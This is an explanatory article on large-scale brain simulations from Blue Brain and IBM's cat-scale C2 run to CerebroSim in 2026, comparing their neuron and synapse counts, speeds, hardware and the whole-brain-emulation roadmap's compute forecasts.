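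In a 2009 lecture Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. He also told IEEE Spectrum (*The Cat Brain Cliff Notes*, 2009) that he wanted a machine that would be conscious and search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio". Blue Brain led to the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme, in 2013. But according to Lu and colleagues, its whole-brain tools modelled the average behaviour of neural populations and had none of Blue Brain's cellular detail.

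In 2015 Markram's group at Blue Brain published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from the rat's sensory cortex, with some 37 million synapses. The project closed at the end of 2024, five years after Markram's deadline, without simulating a human brain. Limited computing power was only part of the reason, since a faster machine would not have supplied the missing data on how neurons are connected.

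### IBM's C2 simulator

At IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha led a competing project. His team's simulator, C2, used single-compartment neurons similar to Izhikevich's and used most of its resources to simulate synapses. It updated neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when a spike arrived.

C2's synapses, unlike Izhikevich's, could learn through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The program therefore has to process each synapse when the sending neuron fires and again when the receiving neuron fires. For a rat-sized network firing at 1 Hz, Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, counts 896 billion synapse updates per simulated second, compared with 55 billion neuron updates at 1 ms steps.

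Communication was also a problem, because each of those neurons had to send spikes to about 8,000 others. C2 gathered all the spikes travelling from one processor to another and sent them as a single message.

The runs grew quickly. The first was a poster result that Modha (2007) described in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, and Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, lists the later ones:

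| Run | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Processors | Memory | Time step | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-scale, December 2006 | 8 million | 6,300 | 4,096 | 1 TB | 1 ms | 10, at 1 Hz |
| Rat-scale, April 2007 | 55 million | About 8,000 | 32,768 | 8 TB | 1 ms | 9 for each Hz of firing |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | About 10,000 | 32,768 | 32 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
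| Cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | About 5,500 | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 643 for each Hz of firing |

The first run simulated 50 billion synapses per terabyte of memory, the second 55 billion and the last two 62 billion. Almost all the growth in synapse count came from larger memories. The abstract of *The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations that "effectively saturate the entire memory capacity" of the machine.

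The number of neurons is less informative than the number of synapses because the team could change how many synapses each neuron had. At 8,000 synapses per neuron, as in the rat-scale run, the cat-scale run's 8.87 trillion synapses would have corresponded to 1.1 billion neurons instead of 1.6 billion. The animal labels also changed. Modha first matched the 8-million-neuron network to one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, but by 2009 he called it 40% of mouse scale.

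Neuron counts alone are not enough to compare these simulations. In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, nearly three times as many as C2's mouse-scale run, and modeled each as a six-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley cell. But each neuron had only about 500 synapses, and one simulated second took 5,942 seconds to run. C2's simulation had more than four times as many synapses in total and ran about 600 times faster.

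Sources disagree about the speed of the cat-scale run. Modha gives it as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time in one place and 83 times slower in another. Lu and colleagues list 643 seconds per Hz next to an average firing rate of 19.1 Hz. If both figures belong to the same run, a simulated second took about 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu 2009), a press release from IBM's partner laboratory at Berkeley, described the run as "near real-time".

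### The cat-brain dispute

Modha's cat-scale paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, a major award for high-performance computing, in November 2009. Within days Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. He called the result a scam, said it was "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation" and accused IBM of deceiving the public. Scientific American reports that he also called the paper a hoax.

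Markram objected on scientific grounds to C2's model neurons, which reproduced little more than the timing of spikes, whereas Blue Brain's reproduced many electrical and chemical details of real cells. By Izhikevich's counts, simulating a detailed neuron with 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes nearly 30,000 times as much arithmetic as simulating an Izhikevich neuron.

Modha never claimed to have made a cat's brain. According to IEEE Spectrum, he corrected every journalist who said he had, insisting on the term "cat-scale". He had made the same point about the rat-scale simulation in 2007, when he answered "No" to the question "Is it a Rat Brain?"

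His team used simple neurons partly because they believed that spikes carry the brain's messages, so a network with the right pattern of spikes would perform the right computation, whatever happened inside each cell. On this view, extra detail would use up computing power and make the important principles harder to find. Simple neurons also ran fast enough for researchers to try many different settings.

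Modha's team also used C2 to test designs for brain-inspired chips before building them, work that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying IBM to do. The team described the cat-scale network as equivalent to 1,000 future chips with a million neurons each. Choosing circuits for such chips did not require simulating neurons with hundreds of compartments.

When the team stimulated the cat-scale model, activity spread through its layers in a pattern similar to recordings from real cortex, and the network alternated between active and quiet periods as brains do during sleep. This is decent evidence that the model captured some large-scale dynamics. But Traub's models had already produced realistic population rhythms with under 10,000 cells, so the result is weak evidence that the model resembled a cat's brain in particular.

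Seung thought Markram's attack also damaged Markram's own project, because anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say that the result resembles a brain, and neither project had a test that could show whether it was getting closer. A simulation needs both a wiring diagram and models of the neurons, and Seung pointed to the worm *C. elegans* as the reverse of Blue Brain's situation. Researchers had the worm's wiring diagram but lacked good models of its neurons, and didn't even know which synapses were excitatory and which inhibitory.

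Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the field had no theory of which parts of a brain a model must include. Markram thought the essential part was the neuron, but it might be something smaller, such as the ion channel. Without such a theory, neither Markram nor Modha could settle Markram's objection that C2's neurons were too simple.

The fraud accusation was wrong, since IBM's team had published what kind of neurons it used, and simulating that many synapses was an achievement in computing. IEEE Spectrum reports that the team spread the work over 147,456 processors with a deviation in load of only 0.3%, which is difficult. But Markram had a point about the publicity. Naming a network after an animal encourages readers to assume that it does some of what the animal's brain does, and this one matched a cat's brain only in size and in some statistics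 of its wiring.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap addressed how much detail a brain simulation needs. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where neuroscientists, computer scientists and others discussed what it would take to scan a human brain, turn the scan into a model and run it. A central assumption was scale separation, which means that at some level of detail the smaller processes stop mattering individually. Computers have this property, since a programmer can ignore the currents inside each transistor, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies affect large ones.

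Nobody knew where the brain's cut-off was, or whether it had one. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" therefore adapted a scheme by one of the participants, John Fiala, with eleven levels running from abstract modules to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most participants thought emulation would need something between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds the chemistry of metabolism. Two expected a more abstract model to be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

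For levels 3 to 10, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the speed and memory needed to run a human brain in real time, along with the earliest year when $1 million would buy enough speed:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (TB) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
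| 5 | Compartments and ion channels | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The dates for memory are separate and sometimes earlier. For level 6, the memory date is 2029, but the processing power would not arrive until 2044. Some later writers quoted 2029 as the date for the whole level.

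Each speed is meant to be the number of things to update multiplied by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. At level 3, for example, 10¹³ connections × 1 FLOP per update × 100 updates per second gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The inputs listed for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the table. That total is for a computer that updates every synapse at every step. If the computer were programmed to update synapses only when a spike arrived, as C2 was, and neurons fired once a second, the total would be about 10¹⁶, a thousand times lower.

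The roadmap's estimate for level 5 contains a unit error. It assumes 10¹⁵ compartments and 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, a rounded version of Izhikevich's count for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. At 1,000 milliseconds per second, this comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The roadmap gives 10²², seemingly because it multiplies by 10,000 time steps instead. An appendix makes the opposite mistake for nearly the same model. It treats 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 per second and gets 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is a thousand times too low.

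Sandberg and Bostrom were relaxed about such errors, because on an exponential trend another factor of ten adds only about five years. That is reasonable as long as the trend continues, but if growth slows, the same error adds more years.

### From FLOP/s to dates

The 2008 roadmap fitted two main trends. Processing power per dollar in commodity computers, measured in MIPS, had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, or every 6.4 years when converted to FLOP/s, which had grown a little more slowly. The supercomputers in the TOP500 had become ten times faster every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008, partly because builders kept adding processors. The thousandfold increase in computing power from level 3 to level 4 would therefore take about eight years longer on the commodity FLOP/s trend than on the supercomputer trend.

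A more serious problem with the supercomputer dates is that they assume a machine costing about $100 million. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* bases them on Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that cost about that much and reached 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. Multiplying Roadrunner's full speed by ten every 3.7 years gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019, which matches the date in the table. Under the roadmap's formula for speed per dollar, $1 million would not buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s until 2026.

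Another of the roadmap's instructions confirms the slip. For a project with $1 billion, the roadmap says to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. This would put a level 4 machine in 2008, when $1 billion would have bought ten Roadrunners, with a combined speed about a hundredth of that required. The commodity dates do match a budget of $1 million, so the two columns differ in budget by a factor of 100 as well as in growth rate.

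Sandberg and Bostrom also fitted trends for memory and found that the amount a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. Engineers call the widening gap between processor speed and the speed of fetching data the memory wall. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory, to get around it.

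### Did simulations grow as fast as computers?

An appendix to the roadmap lists about twenty neural simulations, from Traub and Wong's 100 neurons in 1982 to C2's mouse-scale run. The roadmap's plots of neurons and synapses against time show rapid growth, but it describes the data points as too few for a reliable trend.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the choice of endpoint. From Traub and Wong to Djurfeldt's 22 million neurons in 2006, neuron counts doubled about every 16 months. Using Izhikevich's 2005 run as the endpoint shortens the doubling time to 9 months, nearly doubling the growth rate, because he was willing to wait 50 days to simulate one second.

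Real-time factors varied by six orders of magnitude, although most were between 100 and 1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom attribute this more to researchers' habits than to hardware. Researchers choose a model that fits the available machine, simulate a few seconds because that's what experiments usually record, and accept whatever running time their computer centre allows. If they're right, the largest simulations have grown mostly because the largest computers have, and this growth is not separate evidence of progress towards emulating a brain.

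### The dates against the machines

Three forecasts from these years pointed to 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 date and Markram's ten-year promise both fell in that year, and an IBM team that extrapolated the TOP500 expected near real-time simulation of a human-sized cortex then too. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on the same supercomputer trend as IBM, so the agreement between those two forecasts is weak evidence for the date.

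IBM calculated its requirement by scaling up the cat-scale model, which was 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and, by the lowest of the team's figures, ran 83 times slower than real time on a machine with 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the machine's speed by 0.045 and multiplying by 83 gives about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which the team rounded up to more than 10¹⁸. With a slowdown of 643 instead of 83, the result would be 7 × 10¹⁸. Two years earlier, Modha had scaled up the rat-scale run and estimated 3.7 × 10¹⁶, using a looser standard for "near real-time". The requirement rose nearly 30-fold between the two estimates, while the C2 model gained finer time steps and more elaborate synapses.

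In 2019 the fastest machine in the TOP500, Summit, sustained about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first on the list to pass 10¹⁸, in June 2022. It had about 9,000 terabytes of memory, just over the 8,000 that level 4 requires. By the roadmap's numbers, a machine large enough for a spiking simulation of a human brain therefore arrived only three years later than the roadmap had forecast in 2008.

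The forecast looks worse over a longer period because supercomputer growth had slowed. On the 3.7-year trend, the fastest machine should have reached about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the time Frontier reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸. When El Capitan became the fastest in November 2024, its 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was about 16 times below the trend. The slowest machine on the list, which the roadmap treated as easily affordable for an emulation project, was about 80 times below the roadmap's trend for such machines.

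The roadmap's price forecasts were further off. Frontier cost about $600 million, or roughly $1 million for every 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the roadmap's formula for supercomputers predicted about 40 times as much speed for the money. Its cautious trend for commodity hardware was much closer, predicting that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2023. Memory also cost more than forecast. The 2019 date for level 4 storage implied a price of 12.5 cents per gigabyte, but a gigabyte cost a few dollars that year.

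The roadmap's date for level 5 in humans is 2033. If the fastest listed machines keep to their average pace between Roadrunner and El Capitan, they will reach the required 10²² FLOP/s around 2044, or about 2039 if the unit error is corrected. Zanichelli and colleagues updated the requirements in 2025. The roadmap's dates for a mouse are 11 years earlier than those for a human, which put level 5 in 2022, when Frontier had about a ninth of the necessary speed. In 2025, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer simulated a mouse cortex with multi-compartment neurons, though slower than real time.

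A computer that reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a linear-algebra test may still be unable to simulate a brain in real time. In 2023 Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, and each simulated second took 65 seconds at a firing rate of about 7 Hz. Their model had 47.8 trillion synapses, a twentieth of the roadmap's number. They found that memory access and communication limited the speed more than arithmetic did.

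Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain at any level, even though the roadmap's supercomputer trend implied that hardware for a level 4 mouse emulation would be available in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom gave their dates as the earliest years for sufficient hardware, not as forecasts of when emulations would appear. They warned that progress in scanning and interpreting brain tissue was much harder to predict, because few researchers worked on these problems and no mass market was paying for solutions.

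*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) was too optimistic about how soon the requirements other than computing power would be met, at least for small animals. It identified no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, since computers could already handle the brain of a snail or a fruit fly. For large-scale simulations, it predicted that the main constraints would be computing power and funding for scanning facilities. Computers have since become about a thousand times faster, but there is still no map of every synapse in a mouse's brain to base a simulation on.

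## 2012 to 2026: brain simulations reach human neuron counts

In 2012 Modha's group at IBM simulated more than 500 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. Their program, Compass, ran about 1,500 times slower than real time on a Blue Gene/Q, a later generation of the machine used for the cat-scale run. After that, simulating a large number of neurons was no longer much of an achievement in itself. Later simulations differ more in how many synapses each neuron has, how detailed the neurons are and where the wiring comes from.

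Compass simulated copies of a small circuit that IBM was designing for its neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, rather than modeling brain cells closely. Zanichelli and colleagues list 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip, or 256 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, 500 billion neurons would have about 130 trillion synapses. Lu and colleagues' survey includes a smaller Compass run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which used wiring based on the macaque brain and ran 388 times slower than real time. Cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each, and Compass could fit so many neurons into memory partly because it gave each one far fewer.

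### Two cortex models on the K computer

Japan's K computer had a peak speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In 2013, a Japanese and German team led by Markus Diesmann used it to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses with NEST. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, a real-time factor of 2,400. The team connected the neurons at random because it was testing the software and the computer and did not expect to learn about the brain, according to Medical Xpress' *Largest neuronal network simulation to date achieved using Japanese supercomputer* (2013).

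Each synapse between excitatory neurons got 24 bytes of memory, enough for its strength to change as the network learned. At that size, all 10.4 trillion synapses would take 250 terabytes. The simulation used about a petabyte, or nearly 100 bytes per synapse, because NEST also stored the neurons and the tables for finding each neuron's targets.

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, 2019) describes a simulation of 6.04 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, run on three-quarters of the same machine. Simulating one second of activity took 322 seconds. Per synapse, this simulation was nearly 18 times faster than the 2013 one.

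Much of the gain came from how the team divided up the network. In the 2013 model, any neuron could connect to any other, so every processor had to exchange spikes with all the rest. Igarashi and colleagues modelled a flat sheet of cortex in which neurons connect only to others within 1.3 millimetres. They assigned each processor a square tile of the sheet, so most spikes went to processors with neighbouring tiles. Their simulator, MONET, also exchanged spikes twice as often as the shortest delay required, which let one batch of spikes travel while the processors calculated the next.

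The comparison isn't entirely fair, because random wiring is the worst case for communication and synapses that can learn take more work to simulate than fixed ones. But both teams used the same computer, so none of the improvement came from better hardware.

The 2019 model covered 1,073 square centimetres, about half the area of a human cortex, but its connection probabilities came mainly from experiments on mouse cortex. Igarashi and colleagues expected a simulation of the whole human cortex within five years.

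Three years later they presented a MONET run on K's successor, Fugaku, with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) calls it the first human-scale simulation. But Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) wrote in *CORTEX*, two years after the run, that nobody had yet simulated these three regions together at human scale. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the sources may disagree only about whether about half that number counts as human scale.

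### Most neurons are in the cerebellum

Hiroshi Yamaura, Tadashi Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi also used K and MONET to simulate a human-sized cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The model had 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 578 times slower than real time, while Lu and colleagues report 416 times slower.

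About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, but most of them are tiny cells that take little computing power to simulate because they have very few inputs. The model therefore had 11 times as many neurons as the 2019 cortical sheet but less than a quarter as many synapses.

The probability that two neurons were connected again depended on the distance between them, this time with values from anatomical studies. Yamazaki's team also tested whether the model could reproduce a function of the real cerebellum, a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. During the simulated reflex, the firing rates of the model's main output cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 that experimenters have found in various animals. This is a loose test, but researchers have tested few simulations of this size on any function.

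### The Digital Brain

Lu and colleagues' model, the Digital Brain, covered the whole human brain with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations in parallel.

Its wiring came from brain scans. The team divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, called voxels, and used three kinds of image:

- Structural MRI provided the number of neurons in each voxel.
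- Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, provided the probability of a connection between any two voxels.
- PET scans provided the share of connections that stay within a region.

An average cortical voxel contained about 834,000 model neurons. The scans constrained how many connections ran from one voxel to another, but the program randomly selected the individual neurons to connect.

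Lu and colleagues gave cortical neurons an average of 1,000 inputs each and cerebellar neurons 100. At those averages, the roughly 16 billion cortical and 69 billion cerebellar neurons in a human brain would have about 23 trillion synapses. The largest run had twice as many, so it must have used either a different division of neurons between regions or more inputs per neuron.

The simulation took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity at an average firing rate of 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz. The firing rate more than quadrupled, but the run time less than doubled. A straight line through the results at 7 Hz and 30 Hz suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds did not depend on the number of spikes. The program probably spent that time on work it repeats at every time step, such as updating neurons and synchronizing the GPUs.

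Lu and colleagues also fitted their model to data, which is unusual at this scale. They first tuned a network of 200 million neurons and used the result to set up the full model. They then adjusted the full model until its predicted blood-oxygen signals resembled fMRI recordings of people judging pictures. The simulated and recorded signals had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, and the model's predicted picture ratings had a correlation of 0.655 with the actual ratings.

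This is evidence that the model's regional averages are about right. It is only weak evidence about individual neurons, because fMRI records one slow signal per voxel, and a vast number of wirings could produce the same signal.

Wang and Aimone (2024) point out in their commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers would ideally want simulations that run much faster than real time. At 65 times slower than real time, simulating a month of brain activity would take more than five years.

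### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

In 2025, a Japanese and American team used Fugaku to simulate a much smaller brain region in more detail. Their model of the whole mouse cortex had 9 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's computers, called nodes, and ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GeekWire reports that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. According to the same report, Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, considers it fairly normal for such detailed models to run thousands of times slower than real time.

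In December 2006, 19 years before the Fugaku simulation, IBM's C2 had simulated almost as many neurons, with nearly twice as many synapses, and had run about three times faster. Fugaku's extra computing power went into simulating the neurons in more detail. Fugaku has 48 cores per node, so the simulation had almost one core for each neuron, but it still ran slower than a real mouse's brain.

Even these neurons were simplified. The project page for the team's simulator, Neulite, specifies the "perisomatic" model, which puts active ion channels only at the cell body and treats the branches as passive cables. In real neurons, the branches can produce their own electrical spikes.

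The cells and wiring came from two Allen Institute databases, one of recordings from individual cells and one of connections between regions. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* describes 86 interconnected regions and shows the model at rest. The model could not learn, it left out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave, and its sensory input was crude. Arkhipov told GeekWire that adding all of these properly would require more data, and cautioned that a simulation can be technically feasible and still leave things out or get them wrong.

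Arkhipov also expects a similar model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku. It may well fit in memory, but it would have nearly 700 times as many neurons, so one second of activity would take about six hours to simulate if run time grew in proportion.

### The largest runs compared

In September 2026 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China described a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The team reported that its program, CerebroSim, ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.444 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026, *CerebroSim*). The table compares this simulation with the earlier runs.

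| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | Blue Gene/Q | Over 500 billion | About 130 trillion | Simple chip neuron | About 1,500 | Macaque |
| NEST, 2013 | K | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 2,400 | Random |
| Cortical sheet, 2019 | K | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 322 | Distance rules, mainly from mice |
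| Human-scale cerebellum | K | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 578 (or 416) | Distance rules from anatomy |
| Digital Brain, 2023 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 | Human brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 | Mouse databases |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | Not reported | Human brain scans |

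Feng and colleagues do not report how many seconds of brain activity they simulated. The main part of the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. CerebroSim therefore ran almost 300 times slower than real time if it simulated ten seconds of activity, or about 30 times slower if it simulated a hundred.

### Why the processors do so little arithmetic

The mouse cortex and CerebroSim runs both ran at only one or two per cent of their machines' top speed. For point neurons, this is largely because delivering a spike requires very little arithmetic but involves moving a lot of data.

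Each node of LineShine, for example, has a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and its fastest memory can supply 8 × 10¹² bytes a second. If a synaptic event needs 12 bytes (four each for the target, the strength and the delay) and one addition, the memory can supply data for about 6.7 × 10¹¹ events a second. The processors would then run at about half a per cent of their peak speed. This assumes that the data arrives in perfect order, with no waiting.

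The targets of a spike are scattered through memory, so programs have to wait for data. They can reduce the wait by prefetching, which means requesting data before they need it. Feng and colleagues found that prefetching worked best when CerebroSim fetched data just one synapse ahead. Fetching further ahead slowed the program, because so few synapses are active at any moment that most of the extra data went unused.

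Communication between nodes is also difficult. In the CerebroSim run, each of almost 300,000 processes (separately running parts of the program) sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. The team calculated that messages as small as those in the run would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity if sent individually.

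Lyu and colleagues argue that brain simulations run inefficiently mainly because the delays between neurons vary. A brain simulation has to hold each spike for a different number of steps before delivering it, whereas an airflow simulation can update every point from its neighbours in the same regular pattern each time. They also point out that detailed neuron models are easier to spread over many processors, because each neuron requires more calculation for every spike it sends. They therefore tested their own simulator on simple neurons, so that the results wouldn't make it look better than it was.

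In *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, Végh (2019) compared brain simulation to HPCG, a supercomputer test in which processors constantly exchange data. Végh wrote that supercomputers are 100 to 1,000 times slower on HPCG than on the linear-algebra test used for the TOP500, and predicted that programs of this kind would stay below 10¹⁶ FLOP/s even on far larger machines. CerebroSim has since reached more than twice that speed, so the predicted limit has held up less well than the general comparison to HPCG.

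### The memory wall

The problem has become worse as computers have improved. Over the past two decades peak speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips, 1.4-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the memory wall. Over twenty years they compound to:

- about 59,000 times as much arithmetic per second
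- about 110 times as much data per second from memory
- about 29 times as much data per second between chips

A program limited by communication would thus have become 29 times faster in a period when peak speed grew 59,000-fold.

Memory size has also grown more slowly than computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the TOP500 twenty years later, had 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5,400 terabytes. Speed had grown about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan had roughly 80 times less memory for each FLOP/s. The comparison slightly understates the difference, because the Earth Simulator's speed is a theoretical peak and El Capitan's is measured.

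The move from K to Fugaku followed the same pattern. Igarashi and colleagues expected each Fugaku node to have about 20 times the computing speed of a K node, 10 times the memory bandwidth and only twice the network bandwidth. Memory per node also doubled, from 16 to 32 gigabytes. A simulation moved to Fugaku without changes to its program would therefore have sped up by much less than the increase in peak speed.

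The effect on AI training is smaller because a training program can reuse each number it fetches in many calculations, whereas a brain simulation normally uses a synapse's data once per spike.

### How CerebroSim delivers spikes

Feng and colleagues designed CerebroSim around these limits. Their main change to communication was to bundle small messages. A process groups spikes that are going the same way and sends them together to a relay, which sorts them into new bundles for the next stage. Spikes take more steps to arrive than if they were sent directly, but the network carries fewer and larger messages.

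CerebroSim also takes advantage of the delays that Lyu and colleagues had blamed for low efficiency. (Tianxiang Lyu, the lead author of the earlier work, is also one of CerebroSim's developers.) The average delay is about 76 time steps, so most spikes don't have to be sent immediately. At each step the program sends the urgent spikes first, then fills the remaining space with spikes due later. The receiving process holds early arrivals until they are due, so the simulation's result doesn't change.

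With the standard method, every process receives all the spikes and discards the ones it doesn't use. The whole program ran 59% to 262% faster with bundled delivery than with the standard method.

CerebroSim also improved how work is done within a single process. When several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) deliver spikes to the same neuron, one can overwrite another's result. The Digital Brain prevented this with operations that make threads take turns, which slows them down. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread. Every thread reads the full list of incoming spikes but updates only its own neurons, so no thread has to wait for another.

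With these methods, the whole-brain model ran at 94% of the ideal speedup on four times as many nodes. A half-sized model spread over all 18,432 nodes reached only 71%, because each node had too little calculation to do while messages were in transit. Using more nodes to simulate a network of fixed size therefore brings diminishing gains, which makes real-time simulation harder to reach than a large neuron count.

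### Synapses that need no storage

Storing the connections was also a problem. In a standard format, every process keeps a list with an entry for each neuron in the model, showing where to find that neuron's local synapses. At 8 bytes per entry, a list for 86 billion neurons takes 688 gigabytes. A LineShine node runs 16 processes and would need 16 of these lists, but its 576 gigabytes of memory could not hold even one.

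Most of those entries are empty, since any one neuron reaches only a small share of the processes. CerebroSim leaves the empty entries out. If a process holds targets for a fraction α of the N neurons, and E synapses in total, the memory it needs grows with

αN + E

In a test on 144 nodes, this shorter list reduced memory use to 65% of the standard format.

CerebroSim can also remove the E by generating synapses when it needs them, much as Izhikevich did in 2005. Feng and colleagues cite later work by James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, who used the method on GPUs under the name procedural connectivity. In CerebroSim it works like this:

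1. A neuron fires, and its spike arrives at a process that holds some of its targets.
2. The program combines the neuron's number, the group of connections involved, the timing of the spike and a few other values into a seed for a random-number generator.
3. The generator turns the seed into a list of targets, strengths and delays.
4. The program delivers the spike and discards the list. The next time the neuron fires, the program produces the same synapses again.

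This saves scarce memory by doing more arithmetic, which supercomputers have ample capacity for. The team's generator uses the parts of the LineShine chip built for matrix multiplication, which a spiking simulation would otherwise barely use. In the 144-node test, the method used 21.8% as much memory as the standard format.

That test covered only 0.78% of the model's brain regions, and the full run may have stored its synapses after all. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or about 26 bytes per synapse. That is close to the 24 bytes NEST used for each synapse it stored on K.

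As in Izhikevich's model, regenerated synapses can't learn. All of CerebroSim's synapses are static, but Feng and colleagues say this is because biologists don't yet know enough about learning rules across the brain to model them reliably. Both problems would have to be solved before a network of this kind could form a memory.

### What "100 trillion synapses" means

CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses are connections through which the program can deliver spikes. The number is a measure of the computing work involved, since each spike has to reach an average of about 1,200 targets, but it isn't a count of observed synapses.

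As in the Digital Brain, the wiring comes from MRI. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 voxels and assigned each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter volume. They then used diffusion imaging to set the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to another voxel, and drew the strengths and delays of the connections from normal distributions. No synapse in the model corresponds to one in a person's brain, and a different random seed would produce a different set of 100 trillion synapses.

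The cortex has 18,432 of the voxels, exactly the number of nodes in the run. This suggests the team chose the voxel size at least partly to suit the computer.

The human brain may have more than 100 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain and a more precise estimate of 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone. If the neocortex estimate is right, the bottom of the whole-brain range is too low, and CerebroSim's entire simulated brain has fewer synapses than a human neocortex. The 2012 Compass simulation probably had more synapses than CerebroSim, although they were simpler.

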